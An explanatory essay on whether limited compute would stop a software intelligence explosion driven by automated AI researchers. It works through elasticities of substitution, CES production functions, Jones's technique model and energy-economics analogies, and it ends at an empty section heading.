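# Whether AI research methods can adapt within the timescale of a software intelligence explosion

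## What the dispute over labor and compute in AI research is about

AI research requires cognitive labor and computing capacity. Cognitive labor is the work of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, whether a person or an AI system does it. Research also requires computing capacity because researchers can seldom tell whether an idea for a better AI system works until they have trained or run a system that contains it. Research compute is the part of a developer's computing capacity used for these experiments. It excludes the capacity used to run AI systems as researchers.

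AI developers have so far increased both labor and compute every year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research organization Epoch AI, uses growth rates for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 that are equivalent to multiplying spending on compute by about 3.7 a year and staff by about 2.3. The dispute is about a different situation, in which AI systems have learned to do the research, so the supply of cognitive labor rises sharply while the number of chips stays the same. People disagree about whether progress would also speed up sharply or the new researchers would have to wait for chips.

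### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the case for rapid progress. By software they mean nearly everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its architecture, training algorithm, data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model. Suppose a developer has an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained this automated researcher could then run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for a leading model of early 2025 and millions within a few years, though they add that the first automated researchers may think so inefficiently that ten million of them do the work of a few thousand human experts. The copies improve the software, which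 lets the same chips run more or better copies, and these improve the software again. If each round is faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI software, while the number of chips stays fixed.

Whether the rounds come faster depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and the process fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes less, and efficiency would become infinite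 after eight months if physical limits didn't intervene. The dividing line is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, which keeps the pace constant. Eth and Davidson define the returns to software research as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and an explosion needs returns above one.

The papers in this example require only thinking, but real ones need experiments, and a million extra researchers bring no extra chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some improvements to algorithms help more in large training runs, which would make them hard to find with small ones. Because of this problem, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for the returns from between 1 and 4, based on the historical record, to between 0.5 and 2 once the number of chips stops growing. The threshold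 is in the middle of that range, so whether the returns exceed it depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for compute.

### Substitution and the compute ceiling

Economists have long studied such questions, mostly in factories, using the elasticity of substitution, written σ. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines σ as the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people don't buy more left shoes than right when left shoes get cheaper. Most inputs are less extreme. In a restaurant kitchen with one oven, a second and third cook help by chopping faster and burning fewer roasts, but a twentieth adds almost nothing while the oven is full. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much of the other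 the owner adds.

To turn σ into a forecast one needs a formula for output. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), applies to AI research the one that economists most often use, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is research compute and L is cognitive labor, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. At today's values, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. The parameter ρ is another way to express σ, and is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ equals 1, and positive when σ is above 1.

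With K fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows (at ρ = −1 it is 1/L), so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). This is the compute ceiling, the fastest progress possible with fixed compute and unlimited labor. Davidson assumes α = 0.5, so with ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. At ρ = 0, the formula is defined by its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and the pace rises without bound as labor grows.

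The table gives the pace of software progress as a multiple of today's, with α = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 1,000,000 times the labor | Compute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

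The last four rows are hard to tell apart with ten times the labor, which makes it difficult to estimate σ from the early stages of automation. They differ greatly with a million times the labor.

The ceiling also depends on α. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of leading AI companies' research spending, and in a competitive market that share should equal α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.67 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.7 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to about 7 at ρ = −0.2.

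The absence of a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. In the Cobb–Douglas case (ρ = 0), extra labor alone still counts for less than extra labor and compute together. Ho and Whitfill account for this by dividing their estimates of the returns by three, which puts all of them below one, the threshold for an explosion. Davidson also assumes ρ = 0 but judges the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. They disagree about how high the returns were before this adjustment. The top of the historical range that Davidson and Eth gave, 4, would still be above one after division by three. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would not, and they warn that the data behind any such estimate are poor.

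### A number borrowed from manufacturing

The economic form of the objection comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay mainly about where the economic value of AI will come from, with a short passage on explosions. According to the essay, a software explosion might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But research also needs data from experiments, and if effort and experiments complement each other, any acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so the essay uses one from US manufacturing, where *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) put the elasticity between labor and capital at about 0.7. With that value, the essay concludes, an explosion would fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

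Davidson could not tell where this last claim came from, so he reconstructed it by calculating the ceiling. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which he rounds to −0.4, and this gives a ceiling of five or six times today's pace.

Epoch AI also points out that, among the fields of software its researchers have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each growing by a factor of roughly three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI concedes that it does not show how far thinking could replace them. Its researchers add that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research work without any dramatic acceleration. That is suggestive, although automating some of a researcher's tasks is different from automating all of them. They conclude that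 one should by default treat a software-driven explosion "as an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one", but they do not rule out that AI research is unusual and has a σ of 1 or more.

The published version of Oberfield and Raval (2021) puts σ for US manufacturing between 0.5 and 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 5. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two questions of method. With α at 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 512 for a σ of 0.9 and 1.3 for a σ of 0.3. The corrections favor the skeptics, but estimates that vary this much would constrain a forecast very little even if labor and compute in an AI company substituted for each other the way labor and capital do in a factory.

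Davidson thinks AI research differs a lot from the industries where economists have measured how well labor substitutes for capital. In those studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by a factor of two or so, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but automated researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Better software lets each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them, though this helps only as far as small experiments can stand in for ones near the size of the largest training runs. Finally, he doubts the ceilings that the industry estimates imply for how much extra labor could speed up progress. A ceiling below ten would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up today's progress tenfold, which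 he finds implausible. That is a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and he grants that a skeptic might accept the low ceiling.

He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1) and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the compute bottleneck at 10 to 40%. He gives this estimate very tentatively, in what he calls a rough research note. It also depends on his definition of such an explosion, which is at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware. Effective training compute counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as if they were extra chips. It has lately risen about tenfold a year, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so the definition requires about five years of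 progress at that rate in less than one.

Epoch AI puts the rate of improvement from software alone at three to four times a year, so a 100,000-fold improvement within a year requires eight to ten times the present pace. With α at 0.5, the compute ceiling reaches ten only if σ is at least about 0.77, and the true requirement must be higher because ideas get harder to find. The manufacturing value of 0.7 is below 0.77, and the bottom of Davidson's range, 0.83, is above it. The two positions therefore reach very different conclusions from quite similar elasticities.

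Davidson also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference while labor is only ten to a thousand times the human contribution. But in the table, a thousand times the labor gives a pace of 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0, and 10 is barely enough for an explosion as he defines it.

### How long the elasticity has to change

The argument so far treats σ as a fixed property of AI research. Trammell and Korinek note that in practice the elasticity may vary with the mix of inputs and may also change over time. The restaurant example shows why. An owner with twenty cooks and one oven will eventually rewrite the menu around cold dishes and handmade pasta, so that the extra cooks earn their wages. An economist who measured the elasticity in the week after the hiring would find it close to zero, but one who measured it a year later would find it much higher, even though the restaurant still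 had only one oven.

AI researchers can choose among methods for turning labor and compute into findings. A method covers which experiments they run, at what size, and how they choose and analyze them. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. The short-run elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) applies while methods stay the same, and the long-run elasticity applies after researchers have redesigned them for a new mix. The adaptation period is the time this redesign takes.

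On this view, Epoch AI and Davidson could both be right about σ, but over different periods. If σ is 0.7 for a month and close to 1 from then on, compute delays the explosion by about a month. If σ stays at 0.7 for five years, compute holds progress back for that long, and by then developers will have bought many more chips, so whatever follows is no longer an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

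Davidson explicitly defends the fast view, writing that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks. The slow view is mostly implicit. Epoch AI's essay uses an elasticity from manufacturing and does not discuss how long AI developers would need to change their methods, but anyone who applies such an elasticity to an explosion that might last a year assumes that methods will change little in that time.

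It is unclear how much adjustment the manufacturing value already includes. Davidson describes most estimates as measuring the effect of extra labor on the next year's output, but Oberfield and Raval compared plants at a point in time and separated changes in technology from firms' responses to prices. They would therefore count a newly invented way of making the goods as a change in technology, and their σ would leave it out. That helps Davidson's case, since he expects automated researchers to make inventions of this kind, but it does not show how quickly they could do so.

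Estimates from AI companies do not settle the dispute either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found labor and compute to be strong substitutes in one model and strong complements in another. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still mentioned strong complementarity as a possibility and left a full account of compute's roles to future research.

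Nobody seems to have argued directly that redesigning AI research would take years. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, comes closest. A project can use more researchers at once only if it has ways of dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell calls these parallelization technology and argues that developing them is itself research, subject to the usual limits on research. If the number of automated researchers grows faster than the means of employing them, the surplus is wasted for the time being. He does not claim that adaptation would be slow in every respect. Copies of one AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and he expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use when machines take over from people. In his model, the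 effect on an explosion depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, it does not hold an explosion back. If it lags somewhat, the explosion comes more slowly. If it lags far enough, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, so no explosion happens. He calls the speed of that improvement an empirical question that hardly anyone has studied, and he does not estimate how long a delay would last.

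## Why substitution is harder in the short run than in the long run

Suppose the cognitive labor available to an AI developer rises sixteenfold overnight while its stock of chips stays the same. Its researchers can use the extra labor in three ways. They can put more work into their present method, for instance by checking the code more thoroughly before each experiment and studying the results for longer. They can switch to a known method that is rarely used because it takes too much labor, such as running many tiny experiments and extrapolating carefully from them. Or they can invent a new method.

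Researchers can put more work into their present method immediately, but switching to another method takes time to learn and set up, and inventing a new one takes research that may fail. The measured elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore depends on how many of these responses have happened by the time of measurement.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. A developer starts with one unit of research compute, one unit of labor and a pace of progress of one. Its present method, A, needs one unit of labor for each unit of compute, and further labor adds nothing. Method B needs four units of labor for each unit of compute and gives twice the pace. Method C needs sixteen and gives four times the pace. The table shows the fastest pace the developer can reach with one unit of compute if it can divide that compute between two methods.

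| Methods available | Labor 1 | Labor 2 | Labor 4 | Labor 8 | Labor 16 | Labor 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Cobb–Douglas function, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose labor rises sixteenfold and an economist estimates σ by fitting the constant-elasticity formula to the resulting pace, with α at 0.5. The estimate will be 0 while the developer uses only A, about 0.53 after it switches to B, and 1 after it invents C. No real method is quite as rigid as A. If A had a σ of 0.3, sixteen times the labor would raise the pace by about a third even before the developer changed methods.

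An industry can also switch methods without any plant doing so, if customers move to plants whose methods suit the new prices. Oberfield and Raval's estimate for US manufacturing includes this shift between plants as well as substitution inside plants.

The direction of the difference between the short run and the long run doesn't depend on these numbers. A developer that gains new options can still use its old ones, so having more options never makes it slower. *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand* (Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2019) proves a related result for energy from the Le Chatelier principle, which economists borrowed from chemistry. If firms can change their technology only in the long run, their demand for energy must respond less to a price change in the short run than in the long run. The principle doesn't determine how large the gap is or how long it lasts.

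### Jones's model of techniques

Davidson's claim that adaptation could remove the compute ceiling draws on work by the economist Charles Jones. Davidson cites work from 2003, and Jones's working paper from that year, *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, sets out the reasoning at length. The published version is *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005).

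Jones started from a puzzle. US income per person had grown at a roughly steady rate for 125 years while machines and computers became cheaper relative to consumer goods. According to standard growth theory, both can continue, with capital keeping a stable share of income, only if the σ between capital and labor is exactly 1. Yet most estimates of σ were below 1, and capital's share of income had moved in ways that a σ of 1 rules out. In US agriculture it rose from about 25% in 1960 to more than 40% in 1996. Jones proposed that σ is below 1 in the short run and equal to 1 in the long run, and wrote down a production function with both properties. Without its term for general technical progress, it is

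Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × K\*^α × L\*^(1−α), with ρ below zero.

K\* and L\* are the amounts of capital and labor that the present technique suits. When the actual amounts match them, the bracket equals 1 and output follows the Cobb–Douglas function. Otherwise, output is lower than that function gives. For AI research, suppose K is research compute, fixed at 1, and labor is 16, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −1. A method designed for one unit of labor then gives a research pace of 1.9, one designed for four units gives 3.2, and one designed for sixteen gives 4. In this example, a developer whose methods have adapted only partway, to four units, gets more than half of the gain from full adaptation.

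Jones concedes that a long-run value of exactly 1 is "somewhat arbitrary", and most of his paper tries to justify it. His starting point is that a production technique is an idea. Each technique consists of two numbers, the output b that it gets from a unit of capital and the output a that it gets from a unit of labor. It needs both inputs, so

Y = min(bK, aL),

and whichever input runs short sets the output. Method B in the table has b = 2 and a = 0.5. Each technique on its own has a σ of zero.

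Researchers discover techniques at random. Jones assumes that a and b are independent of each other and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a value x is

P(a > x) = (x/a₀)^(−p) and P(b > x) = (x/b₀)^(−q)

for any x above the minimum values a₀ and b₀. A large p or q means that very good values are rare. High incomes follow a Pareto distribution fairly well, and Jones uses them to explain its main property. When someone breaks the record for the highest income, the chance that they beat it by more than 5% is the same however high the record was. Height is different, because a new record gets less and less likely to be 5% above the old one as the record rises.

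Now take K units of capital and L units of labor. A technique produces at least Y from them if its b is at least Y/K and its a is at least Y/L. Because a and b are independent, one can multiply the two probabilities, which gives

c × K^q × L^p / Y^(p+q),

where c is a constant that depends on the minimum values. If researchers have discovered N techniques, the best one will produce roughly the Y for which the expected number of techniques that good is one. Setting N times the probability equal to one and solving for Y gives

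Y = (cN)^(1/(p+q)) × K^(q/(p+q)) × L^(p/(p+q)).

The exponents of K and L add up to one, so this is the Cobb–Douglas function, with σ = 1 and a weight on capital of q/(p+q). Jones derives the same shape more rigorously, with an extra random factor for luck in the draws. He also checked it by simulating 300 techniques with p = 4 and q = 2, which gave a weight on capital of 0.336, close to the one third that the formula predicts. All the substitution in the model comes from moving between techniques. The same is true in the table, where the best combinations of A, B and C stay close to the Cobb–Douglas row until there are no more methods to switch to.

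### What the model assumes about time

Time enters Jones's model only through N, the number of techniques. In his main simulation, N grows at 10% a year, from 50 to about a million over a century. Discovering techniques takes no resources, their users know a and b immediately, and the economy adopts the best technique without delay and at any scale. These simplifications are reasonable for Jones's purpose, which was to find the shape of the production function after a very long time.

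They matter much more for a software intelligence explosion, because N is finite at any moment. In the table, the pace stops at 4 because the developer has no fourth method. With any finite set of techniques and fixed compute, even unlimited labor can't raise output above K times the highest b found so far. The highest b among N techniques is typically about b₀ × N^(1/q), so raising this ceiling tenfold requires 10^q times as many techniques. Jones's main simulation uses q = 2.5, which means about 300 times as many, or nearly sixty years of discovery at 10% a year.

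Jones chose these values to illustrate the growth of a whole economy, and automated researchers might discover research methods far faster. Still, the ceiling disappears in his model only because discovery never stops. A low ceiling that rises quickly could hold back an explosion as much as a high one that rises slowly, and his long-run σ of 1 is consistent with both.

The argument also depends heavily on the Pareto assumption. In AI research, b would be the progress that a method gets from a unit of compute. The assumption then means that however efficiently researchers already use compute, the next improvement is as likely as ever to be a large one. That could hold over a wide range, but not without limit if some questions about AI systems take a minimum amount of computing to answer. In that case, efficiency has a ceiling however long researchers search. Jones defends the assumption with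 a result by the economist Samuel Kortum, who showed that models in which growth comes from such a search can produce steady growth only if the distribution has a Pareto tail. This is indirect evidence about whole economies over a century or more, and we can infer little from it about experiments in AI.

The independence of a and b matters too. *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* starts from Jones's 2005 model and finds that even very slight changes to his assumptions overturn his result. The long-run σ comes out below 1 if techniques that get a lot from capital also tend to get a lot from labor, because extreme trade-offs between the two are then rare. It comes out above 1 if a and b tend to move in opposite directions. It isn't obvious which case fits AI research. A well-designed experiment often saves both compute and researchers'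 time, which suggests the first. But replacing one large training run with thousands of small ones and a great deal of analysis trades one input for the other.

The constant-elasticity formula describes production that is only as strong as its weakest link. In the Forethought note, Davidson also suggests that AI research may be closer to a "strongest link" problem, in which only one route to better AI has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve the tools around a finished model, or set up a loop in which a model helps to produce the data that improves it. Compute prevents an explosion only if it holds back all of these routes.

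The argument is most persuasive for methods that researchers already know, since switching to them requires no discovery. It is weaker for the later stages of an explosion, because progress with each method presumably gets harder as researchers use up its easiest gains. A developer would then need new methods, so the speed of discovery would matter again.

Davidson also mentions a thought experiment that he thinks comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of automated researchers could do all the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so cognitive labor can in principle replace research compute entirely. Davidson calls this infeasible in practice. The example also leaves out the chips that automated researchers run on. They use far more computing to do a sum by thinking about it than a chip needs to do it directly, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips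 would get less arithmetic done this way.

### Rigid machines

Adaptation can also be slow even when nothing new has to be invented, because firms are tied to the equipment they already own. Before buying a machine, a firm can choose among designs that need different amounts of labor or energy. Once it has bought one, the design fixes those proportions for as long as the machine lasts. Economists call this putty-clay, because capital is soft like putty before the investment and hard like fired clay afterwards. The idea goes back to papers by Leif Johansen in 1959 and Robert Solow in 1962.

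If a firm replaces 5% of its machines each year and energy suddenly becomes expensive, only 5% of its machines will suit the new price after one year, and about 40% after ten. Energy use therefore falls slowly, even though engineers already knew how to build machines that suit the new price. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks use a putty-clay model in which the price change can also induce new technology. In their model, the elasticity approaches its long-run value exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast capital wears out. Jones mentions putty-clay models as another way to resolve his puzzle and says he would be equally happy with that explanation.

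The delay from waiting for old machines to wear out mostly disappears in AI research. Chips are general-purpose machines, and a developer that trained one large model on a cluster last week can run thousands of small experiments on it this week. The rigid parts in the short run are the code, the procedures and the researchers' skills, and researchers can replace those without that wait. Estimates of adaptation speed from industries with long-lived machines may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI research would need.

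An explosion on a fixed stock of chips favors the skeptics in one respect, though. If a new research method would work much better on chips of a different design, the developer cannot get them, however clever its researchers are. To that extent its capital stays clay, or fixed in form, until the explosion is over.

### Estimates for energy

Economists have separated the short run from the long run most clearly for energy. *Models of Energy Use* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 1997) starts from the fact that energy use responds little to price changes over time but varies a lot between countries with different prices. Prices that rise and fall over a few years give firms little time or reason to change their equipment, while price differences between countries can last for decades. This pattern is what one would expect if substitution is hard at first and easier later.

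Kehoe and Atkeson compare two models that both reproduce this pattern. In the "putty-putty" model, which Pindyck and Rotemberg developed in 1983, firms can adjust their existing capital at a cost, but capital and energy remain strong complements even in the long run. In the "putty-clay" model, capital and energy are complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run. When Kehoe and Atkeson impose a tax that doubles the price of energy, long-run output falls by 33% in the putty-putty model and by 5.3% in the putty-clay model. Although the models agree on how energy use responds to prices, their predicted output losses differ sixfold, entirely because of what they assume about the long run. Epoch AI and Davidson face a similar problem, because observing AI research while labor and compute grow together can't show what would happen after a long period with one of them fixed.

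Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between fossil energy and a combined input of capital and labor, for both the short run and the long run. They used annual US data from 1949 to 2009. Energy's share of output rose and fell almost exactly with its price, so firms barely cut their energy use within a year when the price rose. If σ were 1, firms would have cut their use in proportion to the price increase, and the share would have stayed constant. A linear approximation of their model gave a short-run σ of 0.054, with a range of roughly 0 to 0.12, and a nonlinear version gave 0.005. Both estimates imply that, with technology given, the US economy can hardly replace fossil energy with capital and labor.

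They then used this low σ to calculate how efficiently the economy used energy in each year. Energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year until 1973, when the first oil shock hit, and by 2.54% a year afterwards. Growth in the technology that saves capital and labor slowed at the same time, which suggests that research effort moved toward saving energy. To check whether the change only reflected the economy's shift from manufacturing to services, which use less energy, Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but less pronounced change.

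If research could not respond to scarcity, and energy-saving technology grew too slowly by itself, payments for energy would eventually absorb all of output. With research free to respond, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson estimate that energy's long-run share is about 7% and that consumption still grows at about 1.9% a year. In the special case where faster progress in saving one input always requires the same proportional sacrifice in the other, the long-run production function is exactly Cobb–Douglas. They note that Jones's 2005 paper studied a version of this case. The published version of their paper (2021, *Journal of Political Economy*) also finds very low substitutability in the short run and significant substitutability in the long run.

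Energy is probably the nearest parallel to AI research with fixed compute. Nothing can replace this scarce input within a year, but it becomes much less of a constraint when researchers look for ways to use less of it. This supports Davidson's view that σ can rise a great deal through redesign. In the model of Hassler and colleagues, all of that rise comes from new energy-saving technology.

In the same model, however, long-run output can grow only as fast as energy use and energy efficiency combined, because σ is close to zero at any given moment. If the same held in AI research, a developer with a fixed number of chips could progress only as fast as it found ways to get more from each unit of compute, however many researchers it had. US energy efficiency grew 2.54% a year, taking 36 years to rise about two and a half times. That rate reflects how much human effort went into saving energy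 and how long it took to replace cars, buildings and power stations, so it doesn't predict the rate for software. Hassler and colleagues also don't estimate how much faster efficiency would improve with far more research, because they assume a fixed total research effort and study only how the economy divides it.

Casey (2017) combines the two explanations in a putty-clay model where researchers can also direct their work toward saving energy, and the model matches both the short-run and long-run elasticities in US data. Because both mechanisms fit, it is hard to tell how much of the observed delay came from waiting for old machines to wear out and how much came from finding new techniques, which is the only part that would carry over to AI research.

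### Where long-run estimates stay below one

Long-run values of σ can be far above the one-year estimates and still well below 1. Hassler and colleagues mention two such values that other economists use in models of climate and the economy. They are about 0.5 for substituting other inputs for energy over five years, and 0.4 in a model with ten-year periods. Modelers chose these values from a broad reading of the evidence rather than measuring them in a single dataset. If σ in AI research rose from near zero to 0.5 and stayed there, with α at 0.5, the compute ceiling would be only twice today's pace.

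The evidence on capital and labor supports the same conclusion, with more uncertainty. Trammell and Korinek take the present elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be no greater than 1, but they explain steady growth differently from Jones. Capital accumulates and labor doesn't, so labor limits output and firms profit most from developing technology that makes labor more productive. Growth can then continue for centuries with a σ below 1. Jones rejects this explanation because technology has also greatly improved capital goods, and because the models behind it produce purely labor-saving progress only under very special conditions. If Trammell and Korinek are right, however, a long history of steady growth is no evidence that the long-run σ equals 1, and Davidson's main empirical reason for setting ρ at zero becomes much weaker.

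In *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, Pereira estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor using data from 1890 to the early 1990s for Japan and the United States, and from 1870 to the early 1990s for the United Kingdom. The estimates differed from 1 and changed over time.

Measuring a long-run σ is also difficult in principle. Jones reports a finding by the economist Pol Antràs that estimates close to 1 typically come from time-series studies that ignore technological change, which biases them toward 1. Correcting for technological change removes this bias. But inventing a technique for a new mix of inputs is itself technological change, so the correction can also remove the response that Jones's long-run elasticity describes. An estimate below 1 may therefore exclude the effect of invention, while an estimate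 near 1 may count progress that would have happened anyway as substitution. Hassler and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly modeling the choice between kinds of research, but their long-run result then depends on the model.

How far σ falls below 1 matters more for an explosion than whether it falls below 1 at all. The compute ceiling is about a hundred times higher at a long-run σ of 0.9 than at 0.7. A σ of 0.9 would hardly restrain an explosion until very late, while 0.7 would hold progress back even after researchers had finished adapting. The energy estimates show that σ can rise well above its one-year value, but not that it would end up at 0.9 rather than 0.7 in AI research.

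## How the length of adaptation and the growth of labor together decide the outcome

Redesigning research methods is itself research, and automated researchers could do most of it. If the redesign consists mainly of thinking, a sudden abundance of cognitive labor might finish it within days. If it has to wait for chips, as other research does, the shortage of compute also slows the development of methods that need less compute.

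### One redesign at different speeds

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer's cognitive labor rises a thousandfold while its research compute stays fixed. Its present methods have a σ of 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), and redesigned methods would have a σ of 1 (ρ = 0). With α at 0.5, research would run 4.9 times as fast with the present methods and 31.6 times as fast with the redesigned ones. Suppose also that the human staff, at their old pace, would have needed ten years to redesign the methods.

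If the redesign uses compute and labor in the same way as the rest of the developer's research, it starts at 4.9 times the old pace and would take about two years at that speed. At 31.6 times the old pace, it would take about four months. If automated researchers can work out better methods without experiments, the redesign runs at a thousand times the old pace and takes less than four days.

The four-month figure would apply only if the developer already had the methods it is trying to invent. More realistically, the developer would start at 4.9 times the old pace and speed up as it finished parts of the redesign. If its speed rose by the same percentage with each tenth of the work, the redesign would take about eleven months.

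A real redesign would probably mix thinking with experiments. If nine tenths of the work is pure thinking and the remaining tenth is experiments that run at 4.9 times the old pace, the redesign takes about two and a half months, only three days of which is thinking. If half the work needs compute, it takes just over a year. The share of the work that needs compute matters far more than the number of automated researchers. With present methods, compute limits research to 5.7 times the old pace, so a redesign that used compute like other research would take 21 months even with unlimited labor. These estimates ignore that some steps can't begin until others have finished, which is why they give an absurd five minutes for a redesign done by thinking alone with a million times the old labor.

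All these times scale with the assumed ten years, which is arbitrary. If people would have needed two years, every figure is a fifth as long. Davidson suggests that adaptation could take days or weeks. At 4.9 times the old pace, two weeks is enough for a redesign that people could have done in about ten weeks. For a bigger redesign to take only two weeks, most of it would have to need little compute, or better software would have to quickly reduce the compute that experiments need.

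### Methods that trail behind a growing workforce

In the illustration, labor jumps once and then stays the same. During an explosion, methods would have to adapt to labor that keeps growing.

A simple way to describe this is to suppose that methods always suit the mix of labor and compute from some time ago. Call this lag τ, and let labor grow at a continuous rate g while compute stays fixed. The developer's methods then suit a ratio of labor to compute that is x = e^(gτ) times smaller than the present one. Jones's production function, in which output follows the Cobb–Douglas function whenever methods match the inputs, gives the share of the fully adapted pace that the developer keeps:

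share = [α + (1 − α)x^ρ]^(1/ρ) / x^(1−α)

The numerator is how much faster research goes when the developer adds x times the labor to methods that don't suit it. The denominator is how much faster it would go with methods that do.

Suppose labor doubles every month and methods lag by three months, so the developer's methods suit an eighth of its current labor. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the eightfold growth in labor makes research 2.3 times as fast with the old methods and 2.8 times as fast with adapted ones, so the developer keeps 81% of the fully adapted pace. The table shows this share for other lags, and also for a short-run σ of 0.5. The last column shows how much earlier a developer with fully adapted methods would have reached the same pace.

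| Lag | Growth of labor during the lag | Share of adapted pace, short-run σ = 0.71 | Share of adapted pace, short-run σ = 0.5 | Delay, short-run σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times | 98% | 94% | 2 days |
| 3 months | 8 times | 81% | 63% | 18 days |
| 6 months | 64 times | 46% | 25% | 2.3 months |
| 12 months | 4,096 times | 8% | 3% | 7.3 months |

A year's lag reduces the pace of progress by more than nine tenths, but progress still accelerates. As long as g and τ stay constant, so does x, and the developer loses the same fraction of the possible pace every month. In this example, the pace doubles every two months with or without the lag. A constant lag therefore delays progress but, unlike a compute ceiling, doesn't limit it permanently. The delay is shorter than the lag because extra labor still produces some progress even with unsuitable methods.

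In an explosion, however, g rises. If labor starts to double every two weeks and the lag remains three months, labor grows 64-fold during the lag, and the share falls from 81% to 46%. If the lag shrinks to six weeks at the same time, the share stays at 81%. The share depends only on the product of g and τ, so the lag becomes a serious constraint when g rises faster than τ shrinks.

There is some reason to expect the length of adaptation, τ, to fall as the growth rate of labor, g, rises. Labor in an explosion grows because software improves, so g rises in proportion to the pace of software progress. If a redesign takes a fixed amount of research, and compute slows it no more than it slows other research, τ falls by the same factor that g rises. Their product then stays the same, and methods trail by a constant factor throughout the explosion. If redesign is mostly thinking, τ falls faster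 and the lag fades away. If part of the redesign takes a fixed time however much labor and software the developer has, τ has a minimum and the lag grows as g rises.

### A feedback loop that cannot get shorter

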